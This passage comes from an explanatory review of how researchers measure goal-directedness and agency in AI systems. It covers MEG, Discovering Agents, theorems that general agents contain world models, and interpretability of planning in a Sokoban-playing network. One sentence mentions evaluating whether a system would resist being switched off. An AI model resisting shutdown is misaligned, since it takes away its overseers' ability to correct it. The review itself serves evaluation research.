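Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting optimiser also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

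MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the measure. Multiplying *U* by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. This is desirable because the units of utility are arbitrary. But the multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching it. They mention that one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. The score ranges from 0, which a random policy gets, to the sum of log *n* over all decisions, which a policy gets if it is the only optimal one. This maximum is larger in longer tasks, so 0.69 is a perfect score for the mouse but would be tiny for a chess player. If the system's decisions cannot affect *U*, the score is 0.

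Under a further theorem, a system that can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system with a goal for next week must therefore also have one for tomorrow. An evaluator can thus look for evidence of long-term goals in near-term outcomes, but may not be able to tell from it which goal is the final one.

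When the goal is unknown, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The researchers represented the utility function with a small neural network and adjusted it to raise the score. This search can miss the highest score, so it gives only a lower bound on it.

### The cliff experiments

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. A wind pushes it towards the cliff on 30% of moves. It gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

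MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. Measured against the true reward, optimal policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The researchers interpret the fall as a loss of evidence, since success at an easy task is more likely to be an accident, though the small rise at the end does not fit this. When they searched for a goal instead of using the true one, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the real one explained it well. With the one-square goal, the search found only 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward, so the lower bound can fall short even on a small grid.

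The other experiment added random moves. With a tenth of its moves random, a policy scored only 2.4 for the true reward, and with half of them random it scored 0.20. The open search gave 26.1 and 2.9. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprising for a policy that still does the right thing at least nine times out of ten. The likely explanation is that MEG models mistakes as those of a noisy optimiser, which avoids serious errors more than minor ones, whereas these policies were as likely to step towards the cliff as to waste a move in safety. So the score partly measures whether a system's errors fit that model.

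MEG also requires someone to specify which variables are decisions and which outcomes might be goals, and to supply a causal model (a diagram of which variables affect which others). For tasks like CliffWorld, running other policies in the same environment can replace the diagram, but a record of past behaviour is not enough. If the candidate goals include the system's own actions, Shah's problem returns, and every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. For this reason, the researchers say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

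### Measuring without naming a goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to propose a goal. They ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimisation for some reward or other. One way to produce a policy is to choose its action in each state at random. Another is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. Their measure is the ratio

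*G*(π) = P(π | random reward, then optimise) / P(π | random actions)

A policy that is optimal for many reward functions gets a high *G*. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, so a policy that turns up once in a thousand optimisations has a *G* of about 1,000. Nobody can calculate *G* exactly for larger tasks, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of optimised and random policies and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from optimisation, then *G* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

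To favour simple goals, they also use sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states and should require more planning. They can then compare a policy with random policies or with policies optimised for ordinary rewards.

In small random environments, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Optimised policies did this less often and tended to pass through states with more onward connections. But the classifiers could not distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones. When actions had highly random effects, the optimal policies for different rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so classifiers had little to detect.

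Xu and Rivera also tested the method in a simulated taxi game. They took policies that had learned the game and changed 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers still rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is, and they call these experiments inconclusive. They also trained classifiers on the internal activity of a language model, but those results are preliminary. The ratio is clearly defined, but so far there is no reliable way to estimate it.

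### Five tests for a measure of goals

In 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed writing on goal-directedness by alignment researchers and others, and drew from it five tests that a definition should pass. The tests summarise common intuitions, which the reviewers did not necessarily share.

A definition must not count every utility function as a goal. Orseau and colleagues meet this requirement by using a short list of goals or by giving simpler goals more weight. MEG meets it only if the user excludes the system's own actions from the candidate goals, because the formula does not exclude them.

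The more goal-directed a system is, the better a goal-based explanation should also predict its behaviour compared with a mechanical one. The older agent-device comparison is clearly better on this test because it measures exactly that difference, while MEG compares a goal only with random choice. In the empty room, an object that always goes right gets the maximum MEG for reaching the corner within six moves (6 log 4, or about 8.3), although the rule "always go right" explains its behaviour just as well.

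More goal-directed systems should adapt better to new circumstances, but both measures are weak at capturing this because they score behaviour only in the situations it has covered. An observer can add a wall and recalculate, but neither formula requires it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest testing under deliberate changes, as in the causal definition of agents.

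The review also found that alignment researchers expect goal-directed systems to consider consequences further into the future. Neither measure rises simply because a goal is longer-term, and under the theorem about tomorrow and next week, MEG may even be higher for the nearer outcome. This is a minor failing in a general definition, because the review notes that the requirement comes from concern about AI risk and that researchers in other fields count short-sighted behaviour as goal-directed.

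A system should need only minimal competence to count as having a goal, but should score higher the more efficiently it pursues that goal. Both measures tolerate mistakes, as the 66-step route and the 80% mouse show, and the CliffWorld scores fall as random moves increase. But MEG cannot detect a goal that the system has no means of affecting.

### Is the score only a matter of fit?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard emphasise that last point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy does equally well at getting cheese, so a mouse searching frantically scores the same as one that doesn't care. The same is true if the mouse wants to reach a black hole and both directions lead into it. With the wall in place, the object needs eight moves to reach the corner, so its MEG for arriving within six is 0 whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard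 consider these technical problems that could easily be addressed, for instance by first measuring what a system can do and then whether it uses that ability. MacDermott and colleagues say a low score should be read as an absence of evidence, and on that reading a score of 0 is also less damaging.

Their deeper objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today, or just not to be hungry. However many conditions describe the goal, one can add another that also fits the behaviour so far. They see no general way to decide which set of conditions is correct without defining the goals precisely, which would be impractical outside toy examples.

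They also object that the formalism allows for only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do, so the causal diagram has a loop. Game theory can handle this, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, since real AI systems deal with people and with each other. But it doesn't show that there is no fact to measure, and they say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

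They support their case against looking inside systems for goals with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This supports their claim that networks can realise the same goal in many different ways. But it is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, whose classifiers used policies and internal activity, because what a network does with an input may reveal information that is hard to find in its raw weights.

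Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. A score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score. They would rather study how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

The best reply is that a score does depend on a choice of variables, goals and noise, but once someone has made these choices, the system's behaviour settles the result. Anyone who models the 80% mouse in the same way will get 0.19, whatever score they hoped for. Fit is a relation between a model and a system, so it depends partly on facts about the system. Dennett said much the same about his two gamblers, who may bet on different patterns but have no control over whether the bets win.

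The reply also somewhat weakens the objection about fine descriptions. In the empty room, "it wants the bottom right corner" and "it wants to touch the right-hand wall" explain the six moves equally well. Adding an obstacle makes it possible to distinguish them, because an object that wanted only the right-hand wall would have no reason to return to the bottom row after passing over the obstacle. There will always be another pair of goals that no experiment has distinguished yet, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a system will resist being switched off only needs to distinguish goals that lead to different behaviour when someone tries to switch it off.

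Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a modest version of this reply, on which the measures are useful within a limited scope, provided that their users state the assumptions. Stating them matters most when comparing different kinds of system. Both formulas are uniform criteria that apply to anything with inputs and outputs, and would give Block's lookup table the same score as a person who behaved identically. But the person using them must still choose what to count as a decision and as a possible goal. Squares on a grid are an obvious choice for the moving object, but a language model offers no equally obvious choice. If an evaluator describes one system's outcomes coarsely and another's in fine detail, the difference between their scores may be due more to the descriptions than to the systems.

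## A mouse looking for cheese: agents as systems that would adapt

Adding a wall to the grid distinguished an object that always moves right from one whose goal is to reach the corner. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of experiment into a definition, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects.

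Kenton and colleagues contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could stop the water better, but the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could classify the rock as an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does. They add that the method is of little use when a system makes a single choice between two options, because the description of its behaviour can hardly be shortened.

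### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. To test for an arrow, an experimenter intervenes on the first variable, setting it herself while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the second changes. Watching the two without intervening could mislead her. Boilers run most in cold weather, but switching on a boiler does not make the weather cold, so the arrow goes only from the weather to the boiler.

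The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. This mouse cannot see the cheese, and the floor is icy. The graph has three ordinary variables:

- *D*, the direction the mouse chooses
- *X*, the square it ends up in
- *U*, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't

The mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

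*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

One arrow runs from *D* to *X* and another from *X* to *U*. The arrows would be the same if clockwork chose the direction, so this graph cannot show whether the mouse is an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary one gets its value. The mechanism of *X* is the slipperiness of the ice (*p*), the mechanism of *U* is the placement of the cheese (*q*), and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can then change *p* or *q* and see whether the policy changes too.

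| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | right |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose, so it should choose left to reach the cheese on the right. A mouse that knows about these changes will adjust its choice, so the graph gets an arrow from each of the other two mechanisms to the mouse's policy. Clockwork that always points right would not adjust, so it would get neither arrow.

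The experiment can test whether the mouse adapts only if the mouse knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse plays the game many times. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, so the mouse can learn from experience, and the experimenter measures its policy once the learning has settled. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as moving the mouse to the left square, happens in a single later round and doesn't change the policy.

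### The arrow that marks a decision

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but presumably wants only the cheese. Two further experiments illustrate this. In one, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same in every square. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. It can still respond to changes in how it gets cheese, because the cheese has no further effects in the graph. In the other experiment, she makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then stops responding to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been adapting because of the effects its choice would have.

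Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms "terminal" if it remains after the first kind of cut and disappears after the second. The only terminal arrow here runs from the mechanism of *U* to the mechanism of *D*. It identifies *D* as a decision and *U* as what the decision is for.

The full discovery algorithm repeats this for a whole system.

1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, vary one, and draw an arrow to the other if it changes.
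2. Test each arrow between mechanisms with the two cuts, and label the terminal ones.
3. Where a terminal arrow begins, mark the corresponding ordinary variable as a utility. Where one ends, mark a decision.
4. Treat decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect as belonging to one agent.

Researchers can use the procedure without knowing in advance which parts are agents or what their goals are, but it requires a great many experiments. Testing one pair in a system of 20 yes-or-no variables involves fixing the other 18, and there are 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, ways to do that. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods that need more assumptions, and they expect the approach to be most practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

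The algorithm provably recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions and utilities must be connected to one another and separate from those of other agents. Agents must respond optimally to any combination of interventions, and must break ties consistently. Only decisions may have incoming terminal arrows. Finally, the experimenter must be able to make any variable follow any deterministic rule.

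The theorem depends heavily on the assumptions about optimal responses and terminal arrows. They describe a world that already consists of perfect optimisers and ordinary physical mechanisms, and the theorem shows that experiments can tell the two apart. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt, so the theorem is not independent evidence that whatever adapts is an agent. They say that the algorithm will still find decisions under weaker conditions, but may also mislabel other things as decisions.

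The algorithm can also miscount agents. If a person and a robot share one goal, it treats all their decisions as belonging to a single agent. In actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose an action. The algorithm finds two agents here, a critic that aims for accurate estimates and an actor that aims for highly rated actions. In a graph of the same system with fewer variables, it finds only one. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate and say that what counts as a decision depends on the frame, meaning the choice of variables. Their definition uses the same criteria for every architecture, but its result depends on how the system is described, as with the definition of Abel and colleagues.

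### Whether to count the training process

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the modified heater, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent.

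Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and so does the network's policy. If the environment then changes so that "left" moves the system right, the network will keep choosing left where left used to be best. Training in the altered environment would have produced a different network. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained network by itself. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

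The two verdicts are useful for different predictions. Studying the training process helps a developer predict what kind of network a new reward would produce, while studying an existing network helps predict how it will behave after its surroundings change. A frozen policy that fails the test may still steer events very well, and may do as much damage as an agent would, as long as the world stays as it was in training.

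Anyone who counts the process that created a system must also decide how much of it to count, and the choice can change which goal the system gets. If one applies the algorithm to the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues together with its training, the utility is agreement with Stockfish's estimates, because changing those estimates would change the network. The utility is not winning, since training would produce the same network if the rules of chess changed and the stored estimates did not. But if one also includes the researchers, the utility may include winning, because they wanted a strong player and would presumably have replaced the estimates after a rule change.

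Kenton and colleagues give a similar example involving a thermometer. If a graph includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. If the graph leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself is a decision with that aim. If it leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is a decision aimed at a certain kind of thermometer. All three results are reasonable, but they don't make the thermometer an agent, because its designer made the decision in each case. A trained network is harder to assess because it may also respond to things by itself.

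Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should optimize for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on how the user model was made. If developers trained it on records of how people reacted to past recommendations, a change in how recommendations influence people would change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. By their test, the system may then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The original graph could not show this because it omitted the mechanisms.

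### Networks that adapt without changing their weights

A frozen network can still learn during a run. If it has a memory, or takes a long history as its input, it can detect that left and right have swapped and start compensating. Whether its policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. The rule that maps everything the network has observed to an action stays the same, but the rule it follows in any one round changes with what it has learned in earlier rounds.

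The closest case in *Discovering Agents* is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward each time. Its code never changes, but its second choice depends on how the first turned out. Kenton and colleagues give each round its own mechanism for choosing, with arrows from the previous round, and then merge the rounds into a single graph in which the bandit is an agent. By the same reasoning, a frozen network that compensates for swapped controls is an agent during that run, even if its training process is left out.

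This reading of "policy" seems better than the strict one. A person's actions might also follow a fixed rule whose input is everything that has happened to them since birth, and a definition that excluded people for that reason would be useless. But under this reading Block's lookup table also counts as an agent, because it stores a sensible reply to the news that the world has changed. The criterion is therefore still behavioural, though it covers what a system would do if conditions changed as well as what it does now.

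Whether a system is an agent in this sense depends on which changes it has to adapt to and how it can be informed of them. A network that compensates for swapped controls may fail to adapt when the cheese moves. A person can be told about nearly any change in words, but the chess network takes in only a position and a move, so nobody can tell it that the rules are different.

### What a system must know in order to adapt

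A system that responds well to many different changes must have some information about how its environment works. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves how much for a system that makes one decision to maximise one utility. The system's regret is how far its average utility falls short of the best possible. If regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to the environment, the system must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

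One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She cannot experiment on them to find out what works. To make good decisions from the first day, she has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

One condition of the theorem is that the decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, as when a program labels an image. The mouse's task breaks this condition because the mouse's choice moves it towards or away from the cheese. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the condition mainly simplifies the proofs. Another condition is that no single policy is best in every environment, because a system with such a policy would have nothing to learn.

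The most demanding condition is that the system must do well after any "local" intervention on any variable in the environment, and after any random mixture of such interventions. An intervention is local if it changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. The system may be told what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because adapting is easier when the system knows this, and even then it needs the model.

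Finally, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects the utility's spread but not its average.

Under these conditions, the policies of a system with no regret completely determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the system has a little regret, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out good policies from it.

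### Recovering a model by asking for decisions

The proof works by querying the system. Suppose a medical program decides whether to give a drug. Giving it is worth +1 if the patient has a certain complication and −1 if not, and withholding it is worth 0. An investigator knows these values and wants to find *r*, the probability that an infection leads to the complication. She cannot look inside the program, but she can describe a ward to it and see what it decides.

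She first describes ward A, where every patient has the infection, and the program gives the drug. In ward B, where doctors have prevented the complication in everyone, it withholds the drug. She then describes mixtures of the two, in which each patient comes from A with probability *q* and otherwise from B. The drug's average value in a mixture is

*q*(2*r* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = 2*qr* − 1

which is zero when *q* = 1/(2*r*). A program that makes the best decision must switch at exactly this point. If it switches at *q* = 0.625, then *r* = 0.8.

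The investigator has learned a fact about causes from a series of yes-or-no decisions. If she repeats the procedure with a ward where nobody has the infection, she can find out whether infection makes a difference. The full proof works backwards from the utility in this way, one variable at a time, until it recovers the whole graph. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, to see how the errors depend on regret.

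A real system may switch at a slightly different point, so the result is approximate. The investigator also needs to know the system's utility function and the list of variables, so the method infers the system's information about the world from its behaviour and its goal. The methods of Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues also need more than behaviour, because they infer a system's goal from its behaviour and a description of its environment.

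### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem in which the environment stays the same and the goals vary. Here actions do affect the environment, so the mouse is back in scope. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and rules that never change. The system sees the full state and doesn't act randomly. It must be able to pursue goals made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem then bounds the error in a recovered estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state:

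error ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the mouse's ice, *P* is 0.75. If δ is 0.1, a system that can handle goals with 11 subgoals must have information that fixes this probability to within about 0.20. With 101 subgoals the margin is about 0.065, and with 1,001 it is 0.02.

The queries in this proof are either-or goals. For example, the mouse can meet its goal in two ways. It can step left first and then succeed in at most *k* of 100 attempts to go right from the middle square, or it can step right first and then succeed in more than *k*. Its first step shows which result it treats as more likely. As *k* increases, a competent mouse will switch from stepping right first to stepping left first at about 75, and an observer can infer from this how slippery the ice is.

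The multi-step goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that if a system only has to achieve the right result with its next action, its policy may contain no information about these probabilities. So a system can be excellent at immediate goals without having a world model in their sense, a set of predictions about what each action will lead to.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained systems failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the systems learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging because real systems rarely meet a worst-case guarantee, but the environment was very small.

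Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to systems that act randomly and to environments that they can only partly observe. For random policies, δ has to be below one half, because in the either-or goals a mouse that tosses a coin for its first step and then does its best always has at least half the best possible chance of success, without knowing anything about the ice. Any better guarantee requires information, so a system cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a smaller set of goals, each with at most two alternatives, is enough for the result to hold.

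Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose two features of a state always change together. A system can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each combination of the features. But a system that has to cope when someone interferes with one feature must also know which one causes the other, and Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities generally don't determine that.

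### Information without a format

These theorems apply to any architecture. Their proofs assume nothing about neurons, search or training methods, so a hand-written planner and a trained network are subject to the same bound. If a system is competent enough across enough changes or goals, then something in it carries information about how its environment works, whatever its architecture. This counts against the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without learned representations of it. The result is also firmer than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that any good controller must contain a model. Richens and colleagues note that, under the older theorem, even a policy of always doing the same thing would count as a model.

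The newer theorems do not require the information to have any particular form. Someone could work out how slippery the ice is from a list of the best first step for every either-or goal, but a mouse could follow that list without ever predicting a slip. The proofs establish that an outsider could compute the model from the policy. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the system uses the model for planning, or anything deeper about what it knows.

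These theorems show that general-purpose agents need world models in the sense of information that the policy encodes. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes, people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system, and the theorems do not show that an agent needs any of these. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments that other AI systems act in, cites a 2025 proof of this kind as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models, but the proof supports that claim only in the first sense.

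The problem of the training process arises here too, because Richens and Everitt assume only that a good policy is available for each changed environment, and their proof holds wherever the policies come from. If one network handles every announced change without retraining, that network must contain the causal information. If developers retrain a network for each environment, the information must be in the combined training data, but each frozen network may contain far less of it because it has to handle only one environment.

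Richens and Everitt suggest that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of having a causal model. This criterion for understanding has the advantage of being the same for every architecture. It is also demanding, because an evaluator can test only some of the changes that the theorem covers, and a system that passes those tests may fail others. Poor performance doesn't prove that a system lacks a model either. As Richens and colleagues point out, the system may have an accurate model and plan badly with it. A probe of its internal activity might then find information that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

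## A Sokoban-playing network that plans without a built-in planner

Engineers who write a robot's program themselves know without using a probe whether it contains a world model, because they decided whether to include one. The usual classifications of agents come from this kind of engineering and sort agents by the parts their designers gave them. A trained network is hard to classify this way, because training may produce a working part that nobody designed.

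### One household robot, built five ways

The standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, distinguishes five types of agent by the program each one runs, so a robot vacuum cleaner could be any of the five.

A simple reflex version follows rules about what its sensors detect at that moment, such as sucking when there is dust and turning when something presses its bumper. It may clean the same patch repeatedly because it keeps no record of where it has been. A model-based reflex version keeps such a record and updates it using built-in knowledge of how its movements change its position. This lets it follow rules such as "if the area to the left is still dirty, go left".

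A goal-based version also has a description of the state it should bring about, such as every room clean and the robot back on its charger. It works out where different sequences of moves lead and picks one that ends in that state. If someone closes the kitchen door, the goal-based version looks for another way round, while the reflex versions need a rule about closed doors. A utility-based version scores outcomes, so it can choose the quicker of two routes, or leave the last corner dirty when the battery is low.

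Any of these can be made into a learning version by adding three parts. One evaluates how well the robot is doing, another changes its program based on those evaluations, and a third generates new things to try. The robot might begin with a rule to start in the kitchen and change it after finding most of the dust in the hall.

Suppose the robot's program is a single neural network that its makers trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. During training, the whole system is a learning agent, and the network is the part that acts. After training, the agent's type seems to depend on the network's architecture. A network that receives only the current camera image looks like a simple reflex agent, and one with a memory might be a model-based reflex agent. Neither looks goal-based, because nobody supplied a goal or a procedure for comparing routes. But Leela's chess network gives a reason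 to doubt this, since it looks ahead even with its hand-coded search switched off.

### Two definitions from the 1990s

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) object that this covers every program if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time, to pursue its own agenda, and to affect what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because it runs once and stops, and its output doesn't normally affect its next input. A spell checker that corrects text as the user types might qualify. A thermostat qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accept because they think any definition gives odd results in extreme cases.

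A trained network that controls a robot easily meets this definition, because the definition mentions no components. Franklin and Graesser also suggest sorting software agents by control mechanism, with planners, neural nets and machine learning among their examples. This is harder to apply, since a network that had learned to plan would belong in all three categories. "Neural net" describes what the mechanism is made of, "machine learning" how it came about, and "planner" what it does.

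Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes, and takes the initiative to pursue goals. A network controlling a robot alone in a flat could do all of this except communicate, and a developer could add that ability.

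The stronger notion adds that people conceptualise or implement the system in terms they normally use for humans, such as belief and intention. IRMA, a design from 1988, implements these concepts with separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. A trained network has no such structures in its design, so it can meet the stronger notion only if people conceptualise it in these terms. But people can conceptualise almost anything this way, even a light switch. Wooldridge and Jennings exclude cases like the light switch much as Dennett does, by requiring that the simplest consistent description of the system be in terms of beliefs and desires.

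They also classify designs as deliberative or reactive. A deliberative agent has an explicit symbolic model of the world and decides by something like logical reasoning. A reactive agent has no central symbolic model and does no complex symbolic reasoning. Under these definitions, an ordinary neural network is reactive, whatever it has learned.

One project in their survey suggests that this conclusion is premature. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling wrote down facts for a robot, such as that rain makes the ground wet, and a compiler turned them into a digital circuit. The circuit contains no symbols, but one of its outputs is on only when the ground is wet, so it carries that information. All the reasoning with symbols happened before the robot started. Training a network is similar in this respect, except that nobody writes down the facts.

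### Learning to push boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. People usually work out their pushes in advance.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on levels with four boxes. The network is recurrent, so it has a memory that carries over from one move to the next. This memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. Three layers update these numbers, each using the numbers at a square and its neighbours, and in the best all-round version the three layers run three times before every move. Training was model-free, and the designers built in no game simulator or search procedure. The network received 10 points for finishing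 a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step.

Guez and colleagues acknowledge that many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, but they ask how to classify a network that has learned to imitate such a planner almost perfectly. They instead use a behavioural criterion, under which a planner should cope with new situations when there are too many to memorise, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

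The network did well on all of these. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while another system with a built-in mechanism for simulating the future solved 84%, and one whose structure mirrors a standard planning algorithm solved 56%. Memorising positions would not have been enough, because the player and four boxes can be arranged in about 3.3 million ways in a level with 40 open squares, and the walls and targets change from level to level. When the training set contained only 10,000 levels, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on those it had trained on. For a smaller version, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network's performance also fell by only 3.5% when the researchers increased the number of boxes from four to seven.

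They held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running, to test the effect of thinking time. This improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% but did not help a simpler recurrent network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that six extra steps improved performance by 4.7%. The extra time helped most in levels with long solutions. In levels where placing the first box could block the others, the network without extra time tended to place that box about four steps too early.

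The network's improvement with more time is better evidence of planning than its success rate alone, because a stored list of moves for each position would not improve. But the improvement doesn't show what the network does with the time. Its activity might need several updates to settle, whatever it is computing.

### Reading the plan from the memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By their mechanistic criterion, a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The criterion does not include the usual requirement of an explicit world model, and it applies equally to a hand-written search program.

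They first guessed what a plan might look like inside the network. For each square, it might record the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each record has five possible values, which are the four directions and "never". The researchers let the network play, noted what happened at each square afterwards, and trained probes to predict this from the network's memory. A layer stores 32 numbers for each square, and the probe gives each value *k* a score

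score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *g*

where *g* is the list of 32 numbers at that square and *w*ₖ is a list of 32 weights. The value with the highest score is the prediction. The probe has only 160 weights in total, so it has little capacity to solve the level itself. Probes that received the picture of the board instead of the memory did far worse, which is good evidence that the network had worked out the information. In the similar probes of Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024, predictions of box movements were over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead.

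Bush and colleagues then ran the probes after every internal update and drew the results as arrows on the board. Chains of arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and several chains grew at once. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short route that would not work, then changed to a longer one. In others, they switched a box to a different target. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, which allows 15 updates, the arrows matched the network's eventual moves better and better, so extra time seems to help by improving the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that, even when nobody holds it still, the player often walks in a loop before making a push, which gives the network extra time. They also found that the plan changes 60% faster during these loops than at other times.

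Arrows that match later moves could still be a by-product, so the last step was to change them. Adding a probe's weights to the memory at a square,

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

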